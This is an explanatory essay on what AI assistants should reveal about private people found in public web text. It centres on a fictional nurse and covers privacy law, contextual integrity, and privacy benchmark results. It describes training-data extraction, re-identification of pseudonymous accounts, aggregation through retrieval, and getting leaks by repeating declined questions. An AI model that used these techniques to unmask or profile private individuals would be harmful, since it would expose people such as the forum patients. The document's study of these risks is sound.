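# What a Language Model Should Say About Private Individuals Found in Public Web Text

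## How a language model comes to know about a forum user

Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. Developers train these models on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the public web. Some of it is by or about people who never sought attention, such as a patient comparing side effects on a forum or a receptionist on a dentist's website. An assistant may therefore be able to tell a stranger something about them, and people disagree about what it should say. Some think it may repeat anything already public. Others think it should follow the norms of the place where the words first appeared. Still others would remove names before training, set a mathematical limit on what training can reveal, or let the person concerned decide.

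### From a forum post to a model's weights

Developers get web text from crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. Anthropic runs its own crawler, ClaudeBot, on pages that anyone can read without a password, and adds datasets that it buys or gets from other organisations. It says it is not looking for information about particular people, but that names, contact details and biographical facts are included in the text it collects.

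Other datasets start from existing archives. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) traced how DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions, was built. The nonprofit Common Crawl copies web pages into an archive. Researchers then extract image links and captions from the archive, filter them and publish the result for anyone to train on. The archive copies dated from 2014 to 2022, before many site owners began to restrict crawling for AI. Nobody can check billions of items by hand, so the curators relied on software to blur faces. Hong and colleagues still found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that the collection held at least 136,000 images of résumés and 100 million faces that the software had missed. Forum posts are text rather than images, but they are also collected in quantities too large to check by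 hand. OpenAI reports in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that its datasets contain trillions of tokens and that some of the data may include personal information.

Before training, software cuts text into short pieces called tokens, such as a common word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. In the first stage, pre-training, the model takes in a run of tokens and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Suppose a forum post reads "Six months after the transplant I went back to night shifts." Early in training, the model's prediction for the word after "night" is close to random. The training program compares the prediction with the word the poster used, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make "shifts" more likely in that position, and moves on to the next token. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and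 our foundation models are developed* explains that a finished model consists of these weights and the code that runs them. A second stage, post-training, uses worked examples and people's ratings of answers to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

Training data includes forums because people there ask questions in ordinary words and describe their own experience at length, something edited web pages mostly lack. OpenAI names public forums among its sources and tells readers that it may train on what they post there. Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topic forums, had 130.3 million daily users in the autumn of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*), and it sells access to what they write. Google agreed in February 2024 to pay sixty million dollars a year for that access (Columbia Journalism Review,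 2025, *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game*), and OpenAI also has a licence. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it had trained on users' personal data without asking their consent, which Anthropic disputes (Fortune, 2025). Reddit has since planned to test a mode that shows its pages only to logged-in users, partly to keep AI companies from copying them (Vargas, 2026, *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*). Hacker News, a technology forum run by the investment firm Y Combinator, is much smaller, but anyone can read it without an account, so it too fits the developers' description of freely accessible text.

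### A nurse in a small town

Dorrit Vale is a fictional nurse in Lower Tansy, a fictional town of 9,000 people. Her name appears on two web pages, the staff page of the clinic where she works and an eleven-year-old item on the local newspaper's site about a charity swim, which also gives her age at the time. Neither page mentions her health or home address. Vale also posts on a public forum for kidney patients under the name borrowed_bean. In one long thread, she has described her kidney transplant, her medication, going back to night shifts as a nurse, and how hard it is to keep anything private in a small town.

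Vale is a private individual when the question is about her kidney. A person is a private individual if the information asked for isn't relevant to any public role they have, so the same person can be private for one question and not for another. OpenAI applies a similar test when someone asks it to keep personal data out of ChatGPT's answers. Its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* says the company considers whether the person has a public or professional role and whether the information relates to that role. Vale's place of work relates to her role, but her medical history does not.

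Vale's forum account is pseudonymous, meaning that it has a lasting made-up name and does not state who its owner is. Because the name lasts, years of small remarks collect under it. A direct identifier is a detail that points to one person by itself, such as a full name, an email address or a phone number, and Vale has posted none. A quasi-identifier identifies a person only in combination with other details. "Nurse" fits millions of people, and "nurse in a town of 9,000" might fit a few dozen if the reader knew which town. Adding a kidney transplant might narrow that to one person. Linking a pseudonymous account to a real person in this way is called re-identification, and how well current models do it has to be measured.

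The staff page raises a different problem because Vale did not write it. Hong and colleagues distinguish the data subject, whom the information is about, from the data uploader, who put it online, and point out that the subject may not know about the upload or have consented to it.

### Recall, inference and retrieval

An assistant can arrive at a true statement about Vale in three ways. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) classifies privacy incidents partly by the model's role, and three of the roles it lists correspond to these: data-store, inference engine and search engine.

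When a model recalls something about a person, it draws on its weights alone. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known early case, that of a man referred to as Peter W. Given a short snippet of web text, GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produced his work address, email, phone and fax numbers, which a web search found on only six pages. A model has memorised specific training text or facts when its weights store them in a way that lets someone recover them, and getting the model to output them is called extraction. OpenAI and Anthropic both write that their models do not store training text as copies or as a database, which is right in the sense that a model contains no file of documents to open. But training can adjust the weights in ways that leave a particular string of text recoverable, as Peter W's phone number was. How often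 this happens to people who appear on so few web pages is a separate, empirical question.

A model can infer facts about a person from text or images that someone gives it. A user could copy borrowed_bean's posts into a chat and ask how old the writer is and where she lives. Working out an unstated fact about a person from what they wrote is called attribute inference, and it doesn't require the posts to have been in the training data. The model applies general knowledge from training, such as which hospitals do transplants and which turns of phrase belong to which region, to Vale's posts. Models can also infer locations from pictures. Mireshghallah and Li describe a craze in April 2025 in which people gave ChatGPT photographs of dim bars and ordinary street corners, and it often named the place correctly.

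In retrieval, an assistant looks up pages while it answers. The assistant may run one search and summarise the results, while "deep research" modes run many searches and assemble the results into a report. Mireshghallah and Li show one such report that gave the name of a person's pet cat, taken from a comment in a web page's HTML. This detail matters because websites ask for a pet's name as a security question when someone has lost a password. Retrieval can also work inside a single site. Weibo, a Chinese social network, has an AI search feature that finds and summarises users' posts, and in April 2025 people there discovered that searching for a user's ID could bring up personal details.

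One answer can combine all three. An assistant might retrieve the kidney thread, infer from it that the writer is a nurse, and recall from its weights which nearby towns have a clinic.

A fourth possibility is that the model made the statement up. This is usually called hallucination, which OpenAI defines as a plausible but false statement generated by a language model. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5, its main model of 2025, hallucinated less than earlier ones but still did so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

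Their explanation is statistical. Generating true statements is in a sense harder than sorting true statements from false ones, and they prove a bound that comes roughly to this:

error rate in generating ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model can only guess whether a given date is right. Its error rate on that task is near one half, and the bound then implies that nearly every date it generates will be wrong. The number of facts that appear exactly once in a text is a standard way to estimate how many never appeared in it. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect a model that has only been pre-trained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most benchmarks give that answer no marks, so developers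 who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses.

Most facts about private individuals are of this rare and patternless kind. If an assistant answers from its weights with a street and house number for Vale, it may well have invented them, and the address could be somebody else's. A model can also mix invented details with recalled ones. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-2 generated made-up chat-room conversations about transgender rights between two real usernames. Those usernames appeared on the web only twice, both times in private chat logs leaked during a harassment campaign. It is hard for a reader to tell which parts of such a text are invented, whereas a retrieved fact can at least come with a link.

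### Why the route matters for remedies

If the forum deletes Vale's thread and a developer leaves it out of the next training run, the next model will have nothing from it to recall. But models already in use still have their old weights, and anyone who saved the thread can paste it into a chat. An assistant can also still fetch the staff page from the live web while answering, because changing the training data doesn't affect retrieval.

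AI companies also offer websites separate controls for training and for looking pages up. A site owner sets them in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may visit. Anthropic operates three crawlers: ClaudeBot gathers training material, Claude-SearchBot indexes pages for search, and Claude-User fetches a page when a user's question calls for it. If a clinic blocks only ClaudeBot, it has asked to keep its future pages out of training, but Claude can still open its staff page on request. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has also recognised a general "no AI training" signal, which applies only to training. OpenAI splits its crawlers in much the same way, and warns that robots.txt may not apply when ChatGPT visits a page because a user asked it to. Only whoever runs a site can set these controls, so Vale cannot set them for the clinic, the newspaper or the forum.

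She can ask a company to limit what its model says about her. OpenAI accepts requests to stop ChatGPT from giving out particular personal data, and notes that granting one does not remove the data from websites or search engines. Companies also set general rules for answers. OpenAI (2025) trains its models to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if that information is online. Such a rule applies to the answer itself, so it could in principle cover every route by which the information reaches the model, provided that the model can identify which cases fall under the rule.

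Research has concentrated on the first route. Mireshghallah and Li used GPT-4.1 to classify 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% were about leakage of training data, 5.8% about inferring personal attributes, and 0.2% about using search to gather scattered public facts. Paper counts are a crude measure of attention, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

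### Six requests

An assistant might receive any of these about Dorrit Vale. Except in the fifth, the person asking is a stranger who gives no reason.

1. What is Dorrit Vale's job? The clinic publishes the answer on its staff page.
2. What is her home address? Neither page with her name on it gives one, though a property register or a people-search site might.
3. Who owns the account borrowed_bean? The request starts from the pseudonym and asks for a name.
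4. Has Dorrit Vale, the nurse in Lower Tansy, had a transplant? This starts from the name and asks for a medical fact, which she has made public only under the pseudonym.
5. What do you know about me? Vale is asking this herself and gives her full name, but the assistant has only her word that she is Vale.
6. Can you summarise the thread about life after a kidney transplant, without identifying anyone? The user wants what the patients learned and has no interest in who they are, although the details that make the thread useful include some of Vale's quasi-identifiers.

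## The view that public information may be repeated

The most permissive of the five views is that an assistant may tell anyone anything about a person that is lawfully on the open web. In the United States, trade associations and think tanks argue for this view most often, usually when opposing a privacy bill, and much of American law supports their position.

### The case for repeating

On this view, posting is a choice. Anyone can read the kidney forum without an account, and a patient who wants fewer readers can use email or a members-only group. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business groups made a similar argument in 2026 against SB 435, a bill to narrow the state's definition of public information. They wrote in a letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in *SB 435* (2026), that when a person lets a fact become public, her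 privacy interest in it shrinks and everyone else's interest in using it grows.

People who hold this view also argue that a refusal would protect nobody. If an assistant won't say where Dorrit Vale works, the user can search for her name and find the clinic's staff page within seconds.

Lookups also serve good purposes. People use them to verify the identity of someone who sent a reporter a tip, to check whether a rental applicant has a history of unpaid rent, or to find out whether a stranger from a dating site has a conviction for violence before meeting him. An assistant usually can't tell these users from a stalker, so a rule that stops stalkers would also stop them.

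American practice already leans toward this view. According to the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, the United States generally allows automated collection of publicly accessible web data unless site owners put up technical barriers, while European law restricts the use of personal data even when it is public.

### What the First Amendment protects

The strongest legal support comes from two cases about naming rape victims. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), a television reporter in Georgia found a dead girl's name in indictments that a court clerk handed him, and his station broadcast it despite a state law against doing so. Her father sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the station, holding that a state may not punish anyone for accurately publishing what open court records contain. The justices wrote that privacy interests fade once information is on the public record.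 They also cited a draft of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, under which nobody is liable for merely giving "further publicity" to facts already public.

The second case, *The Florida Star v. B. J. F.* (1989), involved a more sympathetic plaintiff. A sheriff's department in Florida left a report in its pressroom with the full name of a woman who had reported a rape. A trainee at a weekly newspaper copied it out, and the paper printed the name, against its own policy. A man then telephoned the woman's mother and threatened to rape the woman again, and the woman moved house. A jury awarded her $100,000, but the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award. The majority held that if a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, the state can punish publication only to further "a state interest of the highest order". One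 of their reasons was that punishing people for spreading what is already available is unlikely to achieve much, which is similar to the argument about search engines.

Business groups cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) to argue that these newspaper cases apply to companies in general. In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. The Assembly committee's analysts thought the case had little bearing on SB 435. The law in *Sorrell* kept data on doctors' prescriptions from marketers but let others have it, and the justices objected to the unequal treatment. None of the three decisions covers whether a chatbot's answer is anyone's speech.

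The rulings are also narrower than people sometimes suggest. In both cases the justices declined to hold that a state may never punish truthful publication. Both cases involved crimes, which are of public significance in a way that a nurse's kidney is not, and in both the government had released the name. The *Florida Star* majority criticised Florida's statute for not covering a gossip who tells the victim's neighbours and colleagues, since that could hurt her as badly as a newspaper story. An assistant that answers one curious person in Lower Tansy at a time is more like the gossip than the newspaper.

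The law sometimes prohibits republishing a home address. In *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick*, the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that an official's exact address was truthful, lawfully obtained and of public concern, but still let the state bar its republication under Daniel's Law, which protects certain officials and their families from reprisals. That law would not protect Vale, who is not an official.

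These decisions limit what a state may punish and leave publishers to decide what to print. In *Cox* the justices wrote that the public must rely on the judgment of those who decide what to publish, and the Florida newspaper had used that judgment when it adopted its policy against naming victims. A company must likewise use its own judgment in deciding what its assistant should say about Vale.

### What California's privacy law leaves out

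State privacy laws rarely test these constitutional limits, because many of them leave public information out altogether. California's is the most closely contested example. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see and delete personal information that larger businesses hold about them, and stop its sale. It does not count "publicly available" information as personal information, and defines the term in three parts:

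- information "lawfully made available" from the records of any level of government;
- information that a business "has a reasonable basis to believe" is lawfully open to everyone, whether through the person herself or through "widely distributed media";
- information that the person told somebody who then made it available, if she "has not restricted the information to a specific audience".

The original 2018 Act excluded only government records, and only if a business used them for a purpose compatible with the one for which the government kept them. The legislature dropped that condition in 2019. A year later, voters approved a ballot measure that added the second and third parts and applied the exclusion to sensitive information, such as facts about health.

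If Lower Tansy were in California, the second part would probably cover the kidney thread, since Vale posted it where anyone could read it. The third would probably cover the staff page. The business groups' example is someone who gives her details to a professional association for its public directory, which is much like a nurse giving hers to a clinic. Consumer Reports objected that the third part could undo the whole Act, because anything a person tells a company would count as public unless she told the company not to share it. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, added that privacy settings are confusing and that the people most at risk are often the least able to use them.

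The exclusion may have a gap, however. The statute, as GovBuddy's *SB 435* (2026) reproduces it, also lists as personal information any inferences that a business draws "to create a profile about a consumer". If a company inferred from public posts that Vale had had a transplant, it arguably could not call that inference public.

The Act has also mentioned AI since 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008* (2024) describes the bill as Rebecca Bauer-Kahan first proposed it. Under that version, information scraped from websites in bulk would no longer have counted as publicly available, and the Act would have listed model weights as a form personal information can take. Industry groups replied that public facts do not become private because of how somebody collects them, and that weights are numbers containing no personal data. Bauer-Kahan withdrew the scraping clause and replaced the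 reference to weights with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

Opponents still asked the governor to veto the bill, complaining in CCIA's *CA AB 1008 Veto Request Coalition* (2024) that it never defined an AI system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Letter on AB 1008* (2024) raised the related concern that the bill's effect would depend on the difference between a model and a system. A system includes the filters and search tools around the model. A developer might therefore argue that its system cannot output Vale's phone number because a filter blocks it, even though someone could recover the number from the model's weights.

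The bill became law in September 2024. The Act now covers personal information inside an AI system, but it still excludes public information, wherever a company keeps it. The clause about scraping would have helped Vale.

State legislators tried to widen the Act's reach with two bills in 2026. SB 435 would have deleted the third part of the definition and the words "reasonable basis to believe" from the second. It passed the state Senate 39 to 0, but an Assembly committee held it in August. SB 923 became law. People can now ask a business to delete what it collected about them as well as what it collected from them, as the law firm FKKS explains in *California Legislation* (2026). That covers a developer that got somebody's details from a third party. But CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026) notes that the new right applies to "non-exempt"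 information, so public posts are still exempt.

### The argument that models are not databases

A developer that trained on the thread can also argue that its model does not hold the thread. Stout (2026) makes this case in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, written for the International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank. He counts text as memorised only if a model reproduces it word for word or nearly so, and by that measure he finds memorisation rare. Recent models given the start of a training passage continue it with the original words about 1–4% of the time. In the study that turned up Peter W.'s contact details, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had GPT-2 generate more than 600,000 texts and confirmed 604 verbatim copies, or about 0.1%. In a later study of open models, 0.03% to 1.4% of outputs contained recoverable training text.

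According to Stout, most of the text that models reproduce appears many times in the training data, as software licences do, or has few plausible continuations. He thinks models are unlikely to reproduce a one-off fact about a private individual unless many websites have copied it.

He concludes that privacy risk arises mainly when a model produces an answer and somebody uses it, and that the law should focus there. He reads American federal statutes as already doing so. They regulate particular businesses, such as hospitals, credit bureaus and banks, and particular disclosures, and none treats a model's weights as a record about a person. He also thinks California's Act does not expressly cover weights. That is literally true, because the legislature deleted the reference to weights, but the clause that replaced it covers systems built on them.

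The percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they are shares of all outputs or of all test passages. A model could recite one patient's phone number to everyone who asked for it using the patient's name, and the percentages would hardly change. The 0.1% is also a minimum, because Carlini's team checked only 1,800 of the generated texts by hand. Stout acknowledges that such tests mostly use ordinary text and do not measure whether someone can extract sensitive personal information. His own list of easily reproduced strings includes addresses and phone numbers. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* also disputes the focus on outputs and finds privacy risks at every stage from scraping onwards.

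Stout's conclusion is awkward for people who think an assistant may repeat anything public. If the risk lies in answers, developers should be careful about all of them, including those an assistant retrieves from the web without having memorised anything. He accepts that the Fair Credit Reporting Act could apply to an assistant whose output is used as a report for deciding who gets credit, a job or a flat. The Act requires accuracy and a permitted purpose. American law may therefore regulate a landlord's check on a tenant, a standard example of a useful lookup, even when every fact in it is public.

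### Practical obscurity

The main objection to the view also comes from the Supreme Court. In *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists asked the FBI for the rap sheet of a businessman whose family company had alleged links to organised crime. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges and convictions. Many of the entries were already public in the files of the courts and police stations that made them, so the journalists argued that he could have no privacy interest in the list. The justices disagreed, because few people would search courthouses and police stations around the country for those facts. They called this protection "practical obscurity", and the FBI's file removed it by putting everything in one place.

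The Supreme Court decided *Reporters Committee* three months before *Florida Star*, and the two rulings are compatible. In *Reporters Committee*, the Court interpreted the Freedom of Information Act to decide whether the government had to hand over a file it had compiled. The ruling does not stop anyone from repeating a fact they already have, so it is not a precedent against an assistant doing so. But the Court did reject the idea that a fact public somewhere carries no privacy interest anywhere else.

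Daniel Solove, a law professor whom the Assembly committee quotes, applies the same reasoning to web scraping. He argues that collecting scattered personal data and making it easy to find changes how private it is, even if none of it was ever secret. Contextual integrity is the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. This theory leads to a separate objection, which would apply even to facts that were always easy to find.

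Gathering facts can also cause harm that none of them could cause separately. Borrowed_bean's remarks about night shifts and small-town life are harmless on their own, and so is the clinic's list of nurses. But by combining them, Vale's employer or an insurer may learn that she has a transplanted kidney. According to this reasoning, often called the aggregation argument, checking whether each fact is public misses what the facts reveal together.

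### Whether search engines had already lowered the cost

People who hold this view reply that search engines ended obscurity for anyone whose name is on a web page long before chatbots existed, and that data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal information, went further. The Assembly committee, citing Solove, reports more than 4,000 brokers with files on 98% of people in the United States. Supporters argue that, by comparison, an assistant only saves its user a few minutes.

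This view is right about Vale's job, because a search for her name brings up the staff page and an assistant that repeats it adds very little. Her address is a harder case. A people-search site may list several women called Dorrit Vale, and an assistant could use the age given in the newspaper's charity-swim item to identify the right one. It would then be doing a small amount of gathering as well as repeating.

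The reply fails for the transplant. No page mentions both Vale's name and her kidney, so a search for the two together finds nothing useful. To connect them, someone has to find the thread, notice that the writer is a nurse, work out which town she means and compare her with the staff of its clinic. Search engines made each of those pages easy to find, but readers still had to compare them, which an assistant can also do. The first argument for the view is weak here too. Vale accepted that strangers would read about borrowed_bean's kidney, but she never told them that she was borrowed_bean, so an assistant that named her would be publishing a new statement.

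A defender can answer that people are free to draw conclusions from public facts and to say them aloud. A colleague who recognised Vale in the thread could mention it to a friend, and few would want a law against that. But the colleague would have to know Vale already and come across the thread, whereas a stranger with an assistant would not, and could ask the same question about every patient on the forum. Researchers have begun to measure the cost of doing this.

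## The view that the norms of the original setting should govern

The patients on the kidney forum know about borrowed_bean's transplant, and anyone in Lower Tansy can find out where Dorrit Vale works. People who hold the second view judge an assistant's answer about such facts by whether it fits the norms of the setting where somebody shared them, not by whether the facts are secret. Their theory, contextual integrity, comes from Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech.

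### The five parameters of a flow

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) set out to explain what is wrong with watching people in public, for instance through closed-circuit television or shopper cards, which older theories of privacy had explained poorly. She borrowed the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life divides into spheres with their own standards of justice, and argued that each sphere also has its own norms for information. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, sorts these into norms of appropriateness, which cover what people may reveal in a setting, and norms of distribution, which cover where the information may go afterwards. Both kinds of norm apply in a public park as much as in a doctor's surgery.

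Her later book, *Privacy in Context* (2010), describes every such norm with five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary;
- the transmission principle, which is the condition on which the information passes, such as confidentiality, consent, legal compulsion, sale, or reciprocity (each side reveals something to the other).

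The norms depend on the roles of the three people. A woman might tell a man about her symptoms because he is her doctor, but not if he were only her neighbour.

The template helps identify changes that are easy to miss. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a video camera whose owner says that any passer-by could see the same people. People can look back at a passer-by, but they can't see who is watching through the camera, so the flow is no longer reciprocal. Court records that move from a courthouse to the web keep their content, but they lose their practical obscurity and reach new recipients under new conditions.

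Privacy in this sense differs from both secrecy and control. Tenants who give landlords details of their finances lose no privacy, because both sides accept that landlords may ask. Consent is only one transmission principle, and in some settings information may properly flow without it. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that a fact told to anyone is "up for grabs", which would mean that a data broker does nothing worse than the town gossip. The broker's customers are different recipients from the gossip's neighbours. An assistant serves as wide a range of people as the broker does, even if it answers them one at a time.

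### Vale's transplant in two settings

To test a new practice, one describes it as a flow of information, identifies the setting, specifies the flow's parameters and compares the result with the norms people already follow in that setting. A departure from those norms counts as a breach unless somebody can justify it.

Suppose a patient on the forum asks whether anyone has gone back to night shifts after a transplant, and borrowed_bean replies that she did after six months. Later, the manager of Dorrit Vale's clinic asks an assistant whether Vale has had a transplant. The assistant compares the thread with the staff page and answers yes.

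| Parameter | Reply on the forum | Answer to her employer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | borrowed_bean, a patient | Dorrit Vale, an employee |
| Sender | the patient herself | an assistant with no part in the forum or her care |
| Recipient | other patients, and whoever else reads the forum | the manager who sets her shifts and could dismiss her |
| Information type | experience of treatment, under a made-up name | a medical history attached to a real name |
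| Transmission principle | offered freely, in return for other patients' experience | given on request, without her knowledge and with nothing in return |

All five entries in the table change, even the first, because the same woman appears in a different role. The case for a change is weakest for the recipient, since the original recipients include "whoever else reads the forum" and the manager could always have read the thread. But he would have read it without her name, so the information type changes even if the recipient doesn't.

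Nissenbaum illustrates the aggregation argument with a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then greets the priest and mentions having been the first person to confess to him. Norms that permit each remark do not automatically permit the conclusion that the guest committed murder. She considers this gap between the data people provide and the data others derive from it one of the main challenges machine learning poses to theories of privacy.

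### When a new flow may replace an old norm

Taken alone, the first test would flag almost any new flow of information. It would flag an assistant that repeats Vale's job from the staff page, because the sender has changed. *Privacy in Context* concedes that the test is "inherently conservative" and adds a second step, in which a new flow can overcome the presumption against it if it is morally better than the old practice. Nissenbaum divides this step into three layers: the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and the purposes of the setting.

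In Vale's case, the manager gains information he can use to plan shifts, and Vale may lose her job. She also loses the privacy her pseudonym gave her, including for everything else she has posted under it. As for fairness, the manager already has power over her, and she can't correct or explain an answer that she doesn't know he received.

The third layer is distinctive. Nissenbaum's example is medicine. Patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to doctors or avoid them, which endangers their own health and other people's. A patient forum also depends on candour. If members learned that employers could ask an assistant who they were, they would have reason to leave out the details that make their advice useful, or to stop posting.

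The setting's purposes can also justify disclosure that the person concerned doesn't want. Doctors must report certain infectious diseases to health authorities whether or not the patient agrees, and Nissenbaum accepts this because it serves the aims of health care. The manager could argue similarly. Transplant patients usually take drugs that weaken the immune system, so a clinic has a reason to know about a nurse's transplant before putting the nurse on a ward with infectious patients. That is a good argument for the clinic having some information, but not for the assistant supplying it, because the clinic can ask its nurses in confidence through an occupational health service.

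The staff page easily passes the second step, since the clinic published it so that people would know who works there. The second step may even support some new flows of information. For example, a summary of the thread that identifies nobody would bring the patients' advice to more people who need it, which is the purpose of the forum.

Training is a flow of information from forum members to a company. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that developers breach people's expectations when they train a public model on text that its writers did not intend to be so public. This is a finding at the first step of Nissenbaum's procedure. The second step might give different results for a model that has learned how patients describe fatigue and for one that can recite which patient wrote what.

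### "But the data is already public"

Social scientists argued about public profiles well before AI developers did. In 2008, for a project called "Tastes, Ties, and Time", researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, released data from about 1,700 Facebook profiles. The profiles covered a whole year group at what the team called an anonymous university in the northeastern United States. The team had removed names and identification numbers, delayed releasing the students' cultural tastes, and made other researchers sign terms of use. Harvard's review board and Facebook had approved the procedures, as Bit by Bit's *Tastes, Ties, and Time* records, but the students had not given informed consent.

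Zimmer (2010), in *But the data is already public*, describes how he identified the university within days without opening the data. The codebook, which anyone could download, described a private, co-educational college with 1,640 students in the class of 2009. Someone had elsewhere called it a New England school, and Zimmer used a college search engine to narrow the candidates to seven. Only Harvard offered the exact list of majors in the codebook, which included Near Eastern Languages and Civilizations. Zimmer did not try to identify any student, but the codebook also showed that the group included one Albanian and two Armenians, who had little anonymity left once a reader knew the college.

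Jason Kaufman, who led the project, replied that the data contained almost nothing that wasn't already on Facebook, so a hacker could just as well go there. According to Zimmer (2015), in *Research Ethics in the Big Data Era*, the team also compared its work to sitting in a public square and taking notes. The comparison fails because the team downloaded a whole year group's profiles every year, joined them to the university's housing records, and offered the result to researchers elsewhere. The codebook's assurance that the team took only what each research assistant could see by default is also weaker than it sounds, because Facebook at the time let students open a profile to their own university and close it to outsiders. An assistant with an account on the same network could therefore have seen pages that the public could not. The team took the data offline within two weeks of its release,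 and it was still unavailable a year later.

In the second dispute, the researchers did less to protect the people in their data. In 2016 Emil Kirkegaard, a graduate student at Aarhus University in Denmark, and a colleague released data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including usernames, ages, locations, sexual interests and answers to the site's personality questions. Zimmer (2016) reports in *Wired Editorial* that Kirkegaard, when asked whether he had tried to anonymise the data, replied, "No. Data is already public." According to Privacy International's *Researchers release a dataset of 70,000 users' OkCupid profiles*, the researchers had not asked the site or its users for permission.

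A critic quoted in Vice's *70,000 OkCupid Users Just Had Their Data Published* pointed out that readers needed an account and had to accept the site's terms to see the profiles. Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, claimed in a tweet that he could connect the sexual preferences and histories of more than 10,000 users to their real names with 90% accuracy. He did not publish the names, so nobody could check the figure, but borrowed_bean is at risk in the same way, through a lasting username with years of detail under it.

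Kirkegaard's draft paper defended the release by saying that it "merely presents it in a more useful form". A follower of Nissenbaum would take this as an admission, because people had answered intimate questions to help OkCupid find them a partner, and the new form made their answers useful to everybody else. The kidney forum requires no account, so Vale has less reason than an OkCupid user to expect a closed audience, but she has as much reason to expect that readers will be there for the forum's purpose.

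Surveys can measure how far ordinary people share these expectations, but the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Nissenbaum describes two large studies she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which participants judged short descriptions of information practices whose details varied. All five parameters affected their judgments. When a description left out a parameter, people could fill the gap differently. A poll that asks only whether companies may use public posts has the same problem because respondents have to imagine the recipient and the conditions. One patient may picture a medical researcher using the posts, while another pictures an insurer.

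### Teaching models to judge a flow

Researchers have tried to get models to make these judgments themselves. ConfAIde gave models short scenarios about sharing information and found that they revealed private details where people would not. PrivacyLens, from 2024, tested agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. Models that recognised a privacy norm when asked about it still broke it when carrying out a task. Both tests are now too old to show what current models can do, but researchers still use PrivacyLens to compare methods.

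The easiest method is to change the instructions. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a prompt that makes a model list each information flow in a task with its five parameters and decide whether to allow it before writing its message. On PrivacyLens, it cut the leak rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 33% to 8% and that of DeepSeek-R1 from 36% to 7%. When Microsoft rebuilt the scenarios with working tools, OpenAI's o3 leaked in 28.6% of the tasks that needed three tools when it had only a general instruction to be discreet. With PrivacyChecker it leaked in 16.7%, still a higher rate than either model had with PrivacyChecker in the first test.

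A second method changes the model. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) had models reason about what a task required before answering, then trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They used about 700 invented examples, each listing details to include and details to withhold. Reasoning alone made some models too cautious. According to Microsoft, it cut the small model Mistral-7B's leak rate from 47.9% to 28.8%, but also lowered its helpfulness score from 1.78 to 1.17 on a three-point scale. After the training, the model leaked in 31.1% of cases and scored 1.84. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked in about 18% of cases both before and after.

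A model that rarely leaks private facts in a single task can leak many over repeated use. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the findings of CIMemories, a benchmark in which a model has a memory of more than 100 facts about an invented user and must choose which to mention in different tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had wrongly disclosed 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after forty. When the testers ran the same prompts five times, the figure reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different runs. Telling models to be careful about privacy led them to share everything or nothing. If something similar happens with questions about people like Vale, someone could get an answer by repeating a question the assistant had declined.

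Most of these tests use other models, or lists that models wrote, to decide what counts as a leak. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) instead asked 599 people recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research. The participants read pairs of messages that an agent might send, marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or left out something the task needed, and explained why. Two participants judging the same message agreed about leaks 78% of the time.

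Tamber and colleagues then tested newer models on 200 scenarios, using model judges that could see the human judgments. The table gives results for three of the tested models, with an ordinary prompt and with one that stressed privacy. A "clean" message includes everything needed and leaks nothing.

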